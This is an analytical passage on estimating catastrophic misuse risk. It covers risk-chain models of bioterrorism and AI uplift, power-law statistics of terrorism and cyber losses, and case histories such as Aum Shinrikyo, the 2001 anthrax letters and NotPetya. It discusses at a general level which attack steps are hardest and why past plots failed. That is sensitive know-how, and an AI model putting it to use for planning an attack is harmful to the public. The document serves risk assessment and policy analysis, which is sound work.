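In real chains, some steps are harder than others, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step is then the main limit on what actors can do. For example, an actor with a 90 percent chance of passing each of five steps and a 0.1 percent chance of passing a sixth has an overall chance of about 0.06 percent. Perfect help with all five easy steps would raise that chance by a factor of only 1.7, whereas a tenfold improvement at the hard step would raise it tenfold. An AI model could therefore score well on most of the steps and still add little risk if it can't help with the one where people get stuck.

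In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Montague, a scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that biology has such a step. Because data are lacking on what attackers could do with modern biotechnology, he tries to derive the answer from general properties. To cause a global catastrophe, he argues, an engineered agent must spread widely by itself and be new enough that defenders don't already know how to respond. Its makers must also develop it like any other technology, through repeated rounds of designing, building, testing and learning.

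These requirements conflict. Anything new to the defender is also new to the attacker, who can't calculate from the design how it would behave in the world, because that depends mostly on the surroundings. The attacker would have to test it repeatedly under realistic conditions, which is slow and expensive. Montague judges this step to be tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and he expects anyone who skips it to fail.

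He concludes that only someone who means to do harm and has large resources could develop such an agent. He rules out lone individuals and very small organisations because they lack the resources for the testing, and accidental developers because the work takes many rounds of deliberate redesign. States have the resources but mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves a narrow range of ideologically motivated groups, large enough to fund the work and small enough to escape notice, and he gives the cults Aum Shinrikyo and Rajneeshpuram as models. He sees a possible exception in farming, where conditions are far more uniform than in the wild.

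Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says argued that weak actors together make up most of the danger, though each is a very small threat. Their abstract gives nearly the opposite as the main result, that the likely perpetrator is highly powered and weak actors become the more likely perpetrators only when the chain gets short. Montague also notes their warning that one much harder step might overturn their conclusion. The two models are closer than he suggests, because his hard step is a special case of their chain and strengthens their finding about powerful perpetrators.

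Nelson's later writing doesn't fit the position he attributes to her either. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes an article she wrote with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They complain that people working on AI and pandemics focus too much on the lone terrorist, which "leaves state-based and terrorist group threats dangerously under-examined".

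### How much the hard step proves

A hard step shifts the risk towards strong actors only if their resources help them pass it. The two-step chain in the table gives 10,000 weak, 250 medium and 8 strong successes. If we add a third step that everyone passes one time in a million, the total falls a millionfold, but weak actors still account for more than 97 percent of it. If resources help, so that the chance of passing the third step is one in a million for weak actors, one in a thousand for medium and one in ten for strong, the expected successes become 0.01, 0.25 and 0.8, and strong actors are the most likely source. Montague therefore needs to claim that money helps with the hard step, as well as that the step is hard. He does, arguing that a clever loner's talent doesn't pay for a testing programme.

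His numbers are much less secure, because he measures nothing to support "tens of thousands" or "tens of millions" and doesn't say how difficulty translates into a chance of success. Suppose it does so directly, and that a million people could manage everything except the hard step. About 50 of them succeed if the chance of completing that step is one in 20,000, but the expected number is 0.05 if the chance is one in 20 million. The two ends of his range therefore give opposite answers about whether a large class of weak actors matters, and he can exclude that class only by treating a very small chance as zero.

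Montague also expects his conclusion to hold as AI improves, because he thinks the obstacle is missing information about the world, and intelligence can't supply data that nobody has collected. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI model could skip the testing altogether, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could make the testing cheaper. Walsh suggests that better predictions could reduce the number of rounds of trial and error, and with it the time and money needed. In 2024 he found too little published evidence to estimate the saving, partly because researchers who test tools that make such predictions usually run the same number of rounds with and without them.

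The conclusion also applies only to new, engineered agents that could cause a global catastrophe. Montague accepts that known agents are dangerous, but thinks existing vaccines and expertise would limit the harm. An attack that kills thousands may not require his hard step, and for attacks of that size the chain could be short enough for weak actors to account for most of the risk. Which class of actor poses the greater risk can therefore depend on the threshold for what counts as a catastrophe.

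These differences lead to different policies. Montague wants less emphasis on controlling access to biological tools, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, because any group rich enough to pass his hard step could easily get around such controls. He would rather intelligence agencies looked for the large footprint of a testing programme. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, recommends DNA screening, stronger safeguards on AI models and more intelligence work. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. Keeping access controls would cause some delay to legitimate research, including research on defences, even if Montague is right about the hard step, but relaxing them if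 he is wrong would remove a barrier at the stage where weak actors most often fail.

### From successful attacks to harm

The risk chain predicts which actors succeed but not how much damage they do, and including damage can reverse the result. In the two-step chain, if a weak actor's success kills 10 people, a medium actor's 1,000 and a strong actor's 100,000, the weak class causes 100,000 expected deaths, the medium class 250,000 and the strong class 810,000. Weak actors then carry out more than 97 percent of the successful attacks but cause less than 9 percent of the expected deaths.

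The damage from something that spreads by itself may depend very little on who released it. In that case, the likely perpetrator is also the likely source of the harm, so the chain's result still applies.

Walsh estimated the expected deaths from an attack by multiplying its chance of success by an assumed toll of 100,000. He divided the attack into five steps, from idea to delivery, and based the chance of success at each step on an OpenAI exercise. In that exercise, 50 people with a chatbot and the internet, and 50 with the internet alone, wrote answers to five tasks that roughly matched the steps. Biosecurity experts scored the accuracy of the answers from 0 to 10. Walsh used the scores as stand-ins for probabilities, drew from them at random 10,000 times, and multiplied the five values together each time. The expected toll was 500 deaths with the internet alone and 1,700 with the chatbot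 as well.

Walsh rightly offers these figures as an illustration. A well-written plan is a long way from a completed attack, as he acknowledges, and the death toll is an assumption. His calculation also more than triples the risk, even though he reports that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Most of that increase comes from multiplication, since an improvement of about 28 percent at each of five steps makes the product 3.4 times as large. The small differences at each step may be real and important, or they may be noise magnified by the multiplication, and it is impossible to tell which from the calculation alone.

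The results of more detailed models can also depend heavily on how much damage they assume an attack would do. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, models lone attackers using six parameters. In this model, help from AI raises the yearly chance of a successful attack from 0.15 to 1.0 percent and adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If the whole increase comes from that higher chance, each successful attack kills about 1.4 million people on average. If each killed a tenth as many, the same change in probability would add about 1,200 expected deaths a year.

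Probability and damage also affect each other. Walsh observes that an attacker who aims for more severe harm may find the materials harder to get and may provoke a faster public health response that limits the damage. He suggests holding one of the two constant to make comparison possible. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it excludes cases where a tool leads attackers to attempt something different.

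### Where the chain's assumptions matter most

Treating the steps as independent can badly understate the danger from a large class, because someone who passes the first step is more likely to be capable and therefore more likely to pass the second. In the three-class example, a million weak actors with a 10 percent chance at each of six steps produce one expected success. If 1 percent of them are more capable than they look and pass each step half the time, while the rest pass slightly less than 10 percent of the time, the average chance per step is still 10 percent. But the expected number of successes rises to about 157, nearly all from the more capable 1 percent.

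This is another form of the amateur biologist problem. A class of actors that looks weak on average may contain a few people who have taught themselves a great deal, and when an attack takes a long chain of steps, those few account for almost all of the risk. Analysts could measure the average novice's ability exactly and still miss most of the risk.

Persistence has a similar effect. The basic chain gives each actor one try at each step, but a patient person can often try again. With ten independent tries, a weak actor's chance of passing a step rises from 10 percent to 65 percent, and the expected number of the million weak actors who pass all six steps rises from 1 to about 76,000. In practice, tries are seldom independent, because someone who fails for lack of understanding will probably fail again for the same reason. An AI model that explains what went wrong would make later tries more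 useful, so its effect on patient attackers could be much larger than the effect measured in a test of single attempts.

The formula also needs to account for intent separately. Sandberg and Nelson's chain begins with an actor who already intends an attack, so the count at each level of power should include only such actors. With twelve steps, the three-class example gives 2.8 expected successes by strong actors and 0.24 by medium ones. If strong actors are ten times less likely to attempt an attack, their expected successes fall to 0.28, about the same as for medium actors. States' general reluctance to use biological weapons could therefore cancel much of the advantage their power gives them.

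The model also assumes that one actor completes the whole chain. Montague points out that a weapon's developer may not be its user, and that a user who depends on a developer is only as capable as that developer. A weak group with a strong supplier or one expert recruit doesn't belong at either end of the power scale. For such a group, access to the right person may matter more than its own skill or money.

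Nobody has measured the chance of success at each step or how power is distributed among people who want to cause a catastrophe, and errors in the chance per step compound as the number of steps grows. If an analyst puts a weak actor's chance at 10 percent per step when it is 15 percent, the estimated chance of completing every step is too low by a factor of 11 for six steps and 130 for twelve.

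## Statistics of past attacks and crimes

Records of past harm allow statisticians to study risk without measuring each step in a risk chain, because an attacker completed every step in each recorded event. Statisticians can count the events of each size and calculate how much of the total harm came from the largest. Terrorism has one of the longest records of this kind.

### How surprising 9/11 was

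The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest event in the RAND-MIPT database of terrorism. *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) examines whether the attacks were unrelated to the usual pattern of terrorism or the kind of event that this pattern produces every few decades. It uses the database's 13,274 deadly events from 1968 to 2007 and counts 2,749 deaths for 9/11, the reported toll in New York.

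Of these events, 994 killed at least ten people. Above ten deaths, a power law with a density exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1 fits the data well. The density exponent describes how fast the number of events with exactly a given death toll falls as the toll rises. Subtracting 1 from it gives a tail index of about 1.4, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths divides the number of events at least that large by about 25.

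As a rough estimate, an attack that kills at least ten people has about a one in 2,600 chance, or (2,749 ÷ 10)^−1.4, of killing at least 2,749. Among 994 attacks that each kill at least ten, the chance that at least one kills 2,749 or more is about 32 percent.

The rough estimate treats the index as exactly known, although it rests on few very large events and a slightly different history would have produced a different value. Clauset and Woodard allowed for this with a bootstrap, a method that resamples the data to see how much the answer varies:

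1. Remove 9/11 from the data, so that it does not influence the estimate of its own probability.
2. Draw a new list of the same length at random from the remaining events. Some events appear several times and others not at all.
3. Fit a tail to the new list. In one version, also re-estimate the death toll at which the tail begins.
4. Calculate the chance that at least one event in that tail reaches 2,749 deaths.
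5. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results. Their spread gives the margin of error.

They ran the procedure with a power law and with two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal. Both eventually fall faster than any power law.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one 9/11-sized event, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail begins at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
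| Power law, start of tail re-estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Statistical tests could not distinguish the three curves, because they run close together over the range of the data. Clauset and Woodard therefore give the probability as 11–35 percent and conclude that 9/11 was not an outlier. That conclusion is fairly safe, since even the lowest of these estimates is about one in nine. The probability itself is much less certain, because the 11–35 percent range covers only the best estimates, and the intervals around them run from 6 to 67 percent.

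Clauset and Woodard also repeated the analysis on the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly and has 38,255 deadly events from 1970 to 2007. The tail was lighter, with a density exponent of 2.91 ± 0.22 above 39 deaths, but the estimated probability rose to 53 percent (interval 12–85 percent). This database has nearly three times as many deadly events, and many of the resampled lists still gave an exponent near 2.4. The power law also fitted less well, perhaps because people tend to report death tolls as round numbers.

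The journal published several critiques alongside the paper. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran Clauset and Woodard's code on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. A 90 percent interval should contain the right answer nine times in ten. It roughly did in four of their six set-ups, but only 64 and 71 percent of the time in the other two. In one of those two, the code tended to estimate a heavier tail than the true one. The real uncertainty may therefore be wider than the table suggests, and the power-law estimates may be somewhat too high.

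Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other critics questioned whether terrorist events are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. White (2013), commenting on the same paper, illustrates the danger of that assumption with American presidents. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecast from the record would have been zero for the next 40 years, but assassins had killed three by 1901. A forecast made in 1902 from the previous 40 years would have predicted about five more in the twentieth century, and there was one.

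Later studies have found similar patterns in other data. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) finds that deaths per attack follow a power law across the 40 cities with the most conflict between 2002 and 2014. Wars seem to have an even heavier tail. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives density exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 for three collections of conflict deaths, or tail indices of 0.54 to 0.64. These studies do not settle which curve is right for terrorism. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026), for example, fits only a power law, based on a theory about how groups of fighters merge and break apart.

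### How much of the harm the largest events cause

The tail index shows whether many small events or a few large ones do most of the damage. The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, in which the power law holds from the smallest event upwards. Let *m* be the size of the smallest event and *a* the tail index. The chance that an event exceeds size *t* is (m ÷ t)^a, so the top fraction *q* of events are those larger than m × q^(−1/a).

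If *a* is above 1, the average size of the events above any threshold is a ÷ (a − 1) times that threshold. The largest fraction *q* are therefore q^(−1/a) times as big, on average, as events in general. Multiplying by *q*, their share of the number of events, gives their share of the harm:

*share of all harm from the largest fraction q of events = q^(1 − 1/a)*

| Tail index | Top 10% of events | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
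|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% of all harm | 5% | 1% |
| 1.4 | 52% | 27% | 14% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% |

An analyst who ignored the largest 1 percent of events would miss little of the harm if the index were 3, but two thirds of it if the index were 1.1.

Terrorism, with an index of 1.4, falls in between. By the formula, the deadliest 1 percent of attacks that kill at least ten people cause about a quarter of the deaths from such attacks, though the share could be anywhere from 22 to 35 percent given the index's margin of error. There were also 12,280 attacks that killed between one and nine people, and together they killed more than four times as many people as 9/11 did in New York. Both the many small attacks and the single extreme one therefore account for a substantial part of the total in this record.

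When the tail index is 1 or below, the mean is infinite and the formula no longer applies. The average of the recorded events never settles down, and the infinite mean also causes problems for decision rules based on expected harm. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) accept that real losses are finite, because the world's money is finite, but defend these models because they often fit the data better than the alternatives. They list tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.65 for detected corporate frauds.

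An analyst can make the mean finite by assuming a largest possible loss, but the expected harm then depends mostly on the maximum the analyst chose. With a tail index of 0.65, raising that maximum tenfold more than doubles the average loss.

### Whether small attacks predict large ones

Clauset and Woodard lean towards the view that one process produces attacks of all sizes. If so, the number of ordinary attacks determines the chance of an extreme one. The yearly number of deadly events rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the fraction that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8 percent.

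They used this to forecast the chance of another 9/11-sized attack between 2012 and 2021. At 400 deadly events a year, the three curves gave 4–12 percent; at 2,000, roughly the level of 2007, they gave 19–46 percent; and at 10,000, 64–94 percent. No attack in those years killed as many people as 9/11, but this is a weak test because the middle forecast also put the chance of such an attack below 50 percent.

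On this view, the two camps mostly have nothing to dispute, because anything that reduces ordinary terrorism also reduces the risk of a catastrophe. But Clauset and Woodard's own data give a reason to doubt this. International attacks, in which the attackers and targets come from different countries, make up only 12 percent of the database. The density exponent for these attacks is about 1.9, so their tail index is about 0.9, compared with 1.4 for all attacks, and a lower index means a heavier tail. If a small class of attackers has a much heavier tail than the rest, a government could prevent thousands of local attacks and hardly change the chance of an extreme one.

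Clauset and Woodard estimate a 48 percent chance of a 9/11-sized event using data on international attacks alone, and a 35 percent chance using the whole database. These estimates cannot both be right, because the whole database includes the international attacks and should therefore give at least as high a chance. Their uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise.

### Harm among offenders

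Criminologists usually count harm by offender, and they find it strongly concentrated by that measure too. *Targeting the Most Harmful Co-Offenders in Denmark* (Frydensberg et al., 2019) covers the 119,069 people whom the Danish police charged together with at least one other person between 2007 and 2017. About 7.5 percent of them accounted for half of the 437,717 charges.

Counting charges gives a shoplifting the same weight as a robbery. To measure harm, the researchers weighted each offence by the prison sentence that prosecutors' guidelines recommend for a first-time offender, and they added weights for crimes that are mostly found through police work, such as drug offences. In earlier Danish work that Frydensberg and colleagues cite, theft and related crimes made up 51 percent of offences but 16 percent of harm, while robbery made up 1 percent of offences and 10 percent of harm.

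With these weights, only 3.6 percent of the co-offenders accounted for half of the harm. The most frequent offenders were often not the most harmful. Compared with other co-offenders, the most frequent offenders had a larger share of charges for burglary and theft and a smaller share for violence, homicide and sexual offences. Known members of organised crime groups made up 7 percent of the most frequent offenders and 13 percent of the most harmful.

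A few thousand people, 1.2 percent of all Danish offenders, caused 24 percent of all the harm. A police force with a limited budget could reasonably decide to watch them closely, but the other offenders still caused about three quarters of the harm. The study also relies on charges, so it misses crimes that the police never solved, and offenders who are good at avoiding arrest may do more harm than the data show.

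Harm can be concentrated among a few offenders without being concentrated in a few events. An offender in the Danish study could reach the top group by committing dozens of burglaries, even if none was a disaster. Criminal sentences also have an upper limit, so a scale based on them would hardly distinguish an attack that killed ten people from one that killed ten thousand. The study is good evidence that a few people do far more than their share of ordinary harm, but it can't be used to estimate how likely anyone is to cause extreme harm.

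### How cyber losses are distributed

Cyber losses are more concentrated than deaths from terrorism. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on more than 150,000 publicly reported security incidents. Between 2015 and 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, about 23 times as much. One incident in twenty cost more than $32 million.

Fitting a log-normal curve and a power law to the median and 95th percentile of these losses allows a rough comparison of the two. The log-normal curve has a mean of about $11 million, fairly close to the actual mean. On that curve, the costliest 1 percent of incidents cause slightly more than half of all losses, and the less costly half cause less than 1 percent. The power law has a tail index of about 0.6, which is close to the range that Chen and Wang give and implies an infinite mean. As with terrorism,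 the two curves give fairly similar estimates for ordinary losses but different estimates for losses larger than any in the data.

The cost of a typical cyber incident has risen faster than that of an extreme one. According to the Cyentia Institute, the median loss rose 15-fold between 2008 and 2024, from $190,000 to $2.9 million, while the 90th percentile rose less than fivefold, from $6 million to $28.5 million. Some of the rise in the median came from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The median loss from ransomware rose 20-fold. For other intrusions into computer systems, the 90th percentile fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. The institute calls this drop "curious" and does not explain it.

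The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study: Xtreme Edition* (2020) covers only the largest cyber losses, 103 events from 2015 to 2019 that cost $18 billion in total. Actors with links to a state were behind one in five of these events but 43 percent of the losses, so their events cost about three times as much as the others on average. Nearly a fifth of all the losses came from a single campaign in 2017, the destructive malware NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military.

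All these figures come from organisations whose losses became public. They include accidents as well as attacks, and they leave out most frauds against individuals, where weak attackers do much of their damage. They therefore probably overstate how concentrated malicious cyber harm is overall.

Cryptocurrency thefts are a useful check, because investigators can trace stolen funds on public ledgers whether the victim is a company or a person. The tracing firm Chainalysis put total thefts in 2025 at about $3.4 billion. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025) reports that a single $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit made up 44 percent of that total, while thieves broke into personal wallets about 158,000 times. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft (Fortune, 2025). The largest theft of the year was more than 1,000 times the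 size of the median, a ratio Chainalysis had never seen before (Payment Expert, 2025).

The balance can change quickly. In 2024, thefts from personal wallets made up 44 percent of the stolen value. Then, on 29 October 2026, a hacker took billions of dollars from Binance, the world's largest exchange. Roberts (2026) reports in *The $6.3 billion Binance hack* that $6.3 billion was affected, nearly twice the total for all of 2025. Slashdot (2026) reported the next day that about $3 billion had been frozen, but the remainder still roughly equals a normal year's thefts. An estimate based on the previous two years, when losses were about $3.4 billion each year, would have given no warning of this.

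### Plots with unconventional weapons

People most fear extreme harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but these weapons have the thinnest record of past attacks. In Clauset and Woodard's data, attacks with unconventional weapons have a heavier tail than attacks with guns, knives or explosives, but they are rare at every size. The rarity outweighs the heavier tail, so the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized event between 1968 and 2007 was 2 percent for chemical and biological weapons (interval 0 to 8.5 percent), compared with 37 percent for explosives.

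Most plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons never become attacks, so a database of deadly events leaves them out. The POICN database, compiled by the START research centre at the University of Maryland, includes them and records which people and groups outside government pursued these weapons, what they sought and how far they got. In a version with 517 events, cults were responsible for 43, or about 8 percent, and criminal organisations for none. Large criminal groups have money, smuggling routes and experience of violence, but little to gain from mass killing, so their absence is some evidence that they lack the intent.

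How a plot ended is harder to interpret. The database distinguishes plotters who gave up, and so lacked lasting intent, from those who tried to make a viable weapon and failed because they lacked the capability. The dispute over why catastrophic attacks have been rare depends on how many plots belong to each group, but outsiders often cannot tell why a secret plot stopped.

The criteria for success in these records are also loose. Radioactive material that someone plans to leave in a building can count as a weapon, so the share of plots that produced a weapon is not the share that could have killed thousands. The database includes only people who had already pursued such a weapon, so it cannot be used to estimate how many considered the idea and dropped it.

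### What the record cannot show

The death toll of an attack depends on the target, the emergency response and luck as well as on the attacker's capability. The 9/11 hijackers had no advanced weapons and got most of their destructive power from the aircraft they seized. The Cyentia Institute found that most of the largest cyber losses began the same way as ordinary ones, with stolen passwords, backdoors and known flaws that nobody had fixed. According to Roberts, Binance first attributed its loss to a single developer's compromised laptop. Earlier research that Clauset and Woodard cite found the power-law pattern in terrorism regardless of a group's size, age or experience. A heavy tail is therefore better evidence that a few events cause much of the harm than that a few exceptionally capable actors are behind them.

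The largest possible event may also be missing from the record. If a power law with an index of 1.4 holds, the next attack to break the record for deaths has a 38 percent chance of at least doubling it and a 4 percent chance of exceeding it tenfold. Extending the curve much further gives almost arbitrary results. The fit to all attacks implies an attack with a million deaths about once in 400,000 years, while the fit to international attacks from the same database implies one about every 7,000 years. The deadliest event behind either fit killed fewer than 3,000 people, so both estimates depend on the limits on damage from bombs and hijacked aircraft working the same way at 300 times the scale.

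New technology could break that assumption in more than one way. If it only tripled the number of attacks, events of every size would become three times as common. If it made the tail heavier, the probability of the largest attacks would increase the most. If the index fell from 1.4 to 1.2, an attack with at least ten deaths would be three times as likely to reach the size of 9/11 and ten times as likely to reach a million deaths.

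Such a change would be hard to notice in time. After a hundred new attacks with at least ten deaths each, the margin of error for the index would still be about ± 0.14, so a fall of 0.2 could easily be mistaken for chance. Clauset and Woodard found much the same probability for a 9/11-sized event when they used only data from before 1998. This suggests that the pattern was fairly stable up to 2007, but their data end there, long before anyone could ask an AI model for help.

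## Case histories of capable and incapable attackers

Databases of attacks record how many people died, but rarely what the attackers were trying to do or what stopped them from doing more harm. Case histories provide that information for a few well-studied attackers. The attackers in this table range from a recluse to a state, and those with more resources did not consistently cause more harm.

| Case | Resources | Apparent aim | Actual harm |
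|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks, 1990–1993 | Thousands of members, millions of dollars, a virologist and a doctor | Mass killing | No known deaths or illnesses |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks, 1994–1995 | The same cult | Mass killing | 22 deaths, thousands injured |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Allegedly one specialist with a military laboratory | Allegedly to revive a vaccine programme | 5 deaths, 17 others ill |
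| Theodore Kaczynski's bombs, 1978–1995 | One man in a cabin | Killing individuals, and once an airliner's passengers | 3 deaths, more than 20 injured |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A Russian military intelligence unit | Damage to Ukraine | Billions of dollars of losses on several continents |

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga school in Tokyo. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and offices in three other countries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. The cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's 1990 parliamentary election but won almost no votes. Asahara then seems to have decided to bring about the apocalypse himself.

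The cult tried biological weapons first. It made many tonnes of liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin or anthrax bacteria, and released it near targets including two American naval bases and the Japanese parliament. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. One member fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and would probably have failed at several later stages even if it had.

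Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, investigated the reasons by interviewing former cult leaders, some on death row. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reprints the summary from their first edition. The leaders did most of the key work themselves, which kept the programme secret but left them without many of the skills they needed. The strict hierarchy gave money and authority to people with poor judgement. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) adds that the head of the biological work was a virologist with little experience of bacteria, and that leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

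The chemical programme depended less on that kind of practical experience, and it succeeded. In June 1994 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people, according to Japan's security intelligence agency (PSIA, *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*). On 20 March 1995 it attacked five trains on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000 (The Japan Times, 2025). The 14 include a victim who died in 2020 (iNFOnews, *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, 2025).

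That toll understates what the cult could have done with its sarin. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a 2026 article based on interviews with biosecurity researchers, David Manheim says the cult had not worked out where and how to release it. The article estimates the original plan could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands. Aum had therefore made the weapon, which most people think of as the hard step, but then did badly at releasing it.

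Police could have stopped the cult much earlier. When neighbours complained about a foul smell during one of the anthrax releases in 1993, police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. Yet the cult reacted strongly to the threat of a raid. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the others assumed a search would follow and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. Policing therefore caused some of Aum's apparent incapacity, even though the police did not know what they were disrupting.

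### A specialist and a recluse

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), about 10,000 people who might have been exposed took antibiotics, and one mail-sorting centre stayed closed for more than three years.

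The department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, acted alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years and, by the department's account, was one of very few researchers in the country who could have made such pure spores. The department says his motive was to rescue his vaccine programme, which was failing before the attacks and recovered after them.

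Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so the case was never tested in court. An expert committee of the National Academies found the genetic evidence consistent with the FBI's account but not sufficient to prove it (*Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty.

If the department is right, one employee succeeded where a cult with thousands of members had failed, because his job had already given him the material, the equipment and decades of practice. Given his alleged motive, the five deaths are also a poor measure of his capability. Frightening the public would have been enough to revive interest in a vaccine, and two of the letters told their readers to take penicillin. Ability and motive are usually found in different people. Ivins is an exception, but perhaps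 only a partial one, since the motive the department described did not require mass killing.

Kaczynski, by contrast, was limited to what he could build by hand, alone. He had studied mathematics at Harvard, but from 1971 he lived in a Montana cabin without electricity or running water (HISTORY.com, *Unabomber (Ted Kaczynski)*, 2018). He attacked academics, business executives and others with 16 home-made bombs. The FBI counts three people killed and 24 injured over 17 years. Working alone also protected him, because he told nobody about his crimes and had no accomplice who could inform on him. Investigators caught him only in 1996, after his brother recognised the ideas in his published manifesto.

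Kaczynski's death toll was small partly because of luck. On 15 November 1979, one of his bombs partially detonated in the hold of an airliner with 78 people on board. The aircraft filled with smoke but landed safely, and 12 passengers needed treatment. According to Wikipedia's *American Airlines Flight 444*, investigators later determined that the bomb could have destroyed the aircraft if it had worked correctly. If everyone on board had died, Kaczynski would have killed 81 people instead of 3, with the same skill and budget.

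### A state that did not contain its weapon

NotPetya shows a different kind of gap between intended and actual harm. In June 2017 the malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House called the attack part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine, and put the damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas at billions of dollars. Russia denied responsibility. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of a Russian military intelligence unit over this and other attacks (Willkie, *DOJ indicts six Russian hackers accused of unleashing NotPetya malware*, 2020).

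The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Axios also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. If so, the attackers mostly hit their target, but the damage elsewhere was still enough to make NotPetya one of the costliest cyberattacks on record.

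Aum and Kaczynski wanted to do more harm than they managed. NotPetya's makers probably did more harm than their aims required, at least outside Ukraine, although outsiders cannot be sure how much they cared. An analyst who assumed that states do only as much harm as their strategic aims require would have underestimated the damage. Restraint protects bystanders only if the attacker can also control the weapon, and self-copying malware is hard to control.

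### The inept majority

Most would-be terrorists never come close to these results. The political scientist John Mueller edited a casebook, *Terrorism Since 9/11: The American Cases*, about Islamist extremists who targeted the United States. In a 2012 article, *The Terrorism Delusion*, Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart reviewed 50 of these cases. The deadliest was a 2009 shooting at the Fort Hood army base, where one man killed 13 people. In the decade after 9/11, none of the plotters managed to set off even a simple bomb in the United States.

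Many of the plots failed because an informant or undercover officer had joined them, and in some cases the government's agent supplied a fake bomb. Others failed for technical reasons. A passenger on a flight to Detroit in 2009 could not properly detonate the explosive in his underwear, and a car bomb in New York's Times Square in 2010 did not explode. The case studies describe the plotters with words like "incompetent", "amateurish" and "foolish".

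Broader studies also give ordinary vigilance much of the credit for foiling plots. Erik Dahl's *The Plots That Failed* (2011) covers 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets over about 25 years and finds that human informants and routine police work stopped more of them than sophisticated intelligence did. *Building on Clues*, by Kevin Strom and colleagues, examines 86 plots from 1999 to 2009, some foiled and some carried out. It finds that observations by police officers or members of the public exposed more than 80 percent of the foiled plots.

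Better-resourced groups have also failed with unconventional weapons. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes al-Qaeda's attempt to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan as only mildly serious, poorly carried out and without result. Al-Qaeda had killed thousands of people with hijacked aircraft, so it did not fail because it was unwilling to kill on a large scale.

### Why biological attacks have been rare

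Counts of past biological attacks vary with the definition, but all are small. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, list three confirmed attempts by terrorists to use biological agents against people: Aum's, the anthrax letters, and a 1984 attack in which the Rajneesh cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon to keep voters away from an election. Only the letters killed anyone. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier.

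One explanation is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people cannot fully write down and usually learn by practising beside someone who has it. Jefferson and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The first is unwritten knowledge that its owner could explain if asked. The second is physical skill, which a person acquires only by repeated practice. The third belongs to teams whose members have learned to combine their specialities and could not reproduce the result individually. Better instructions can replace the first kind but help much less with the other two.

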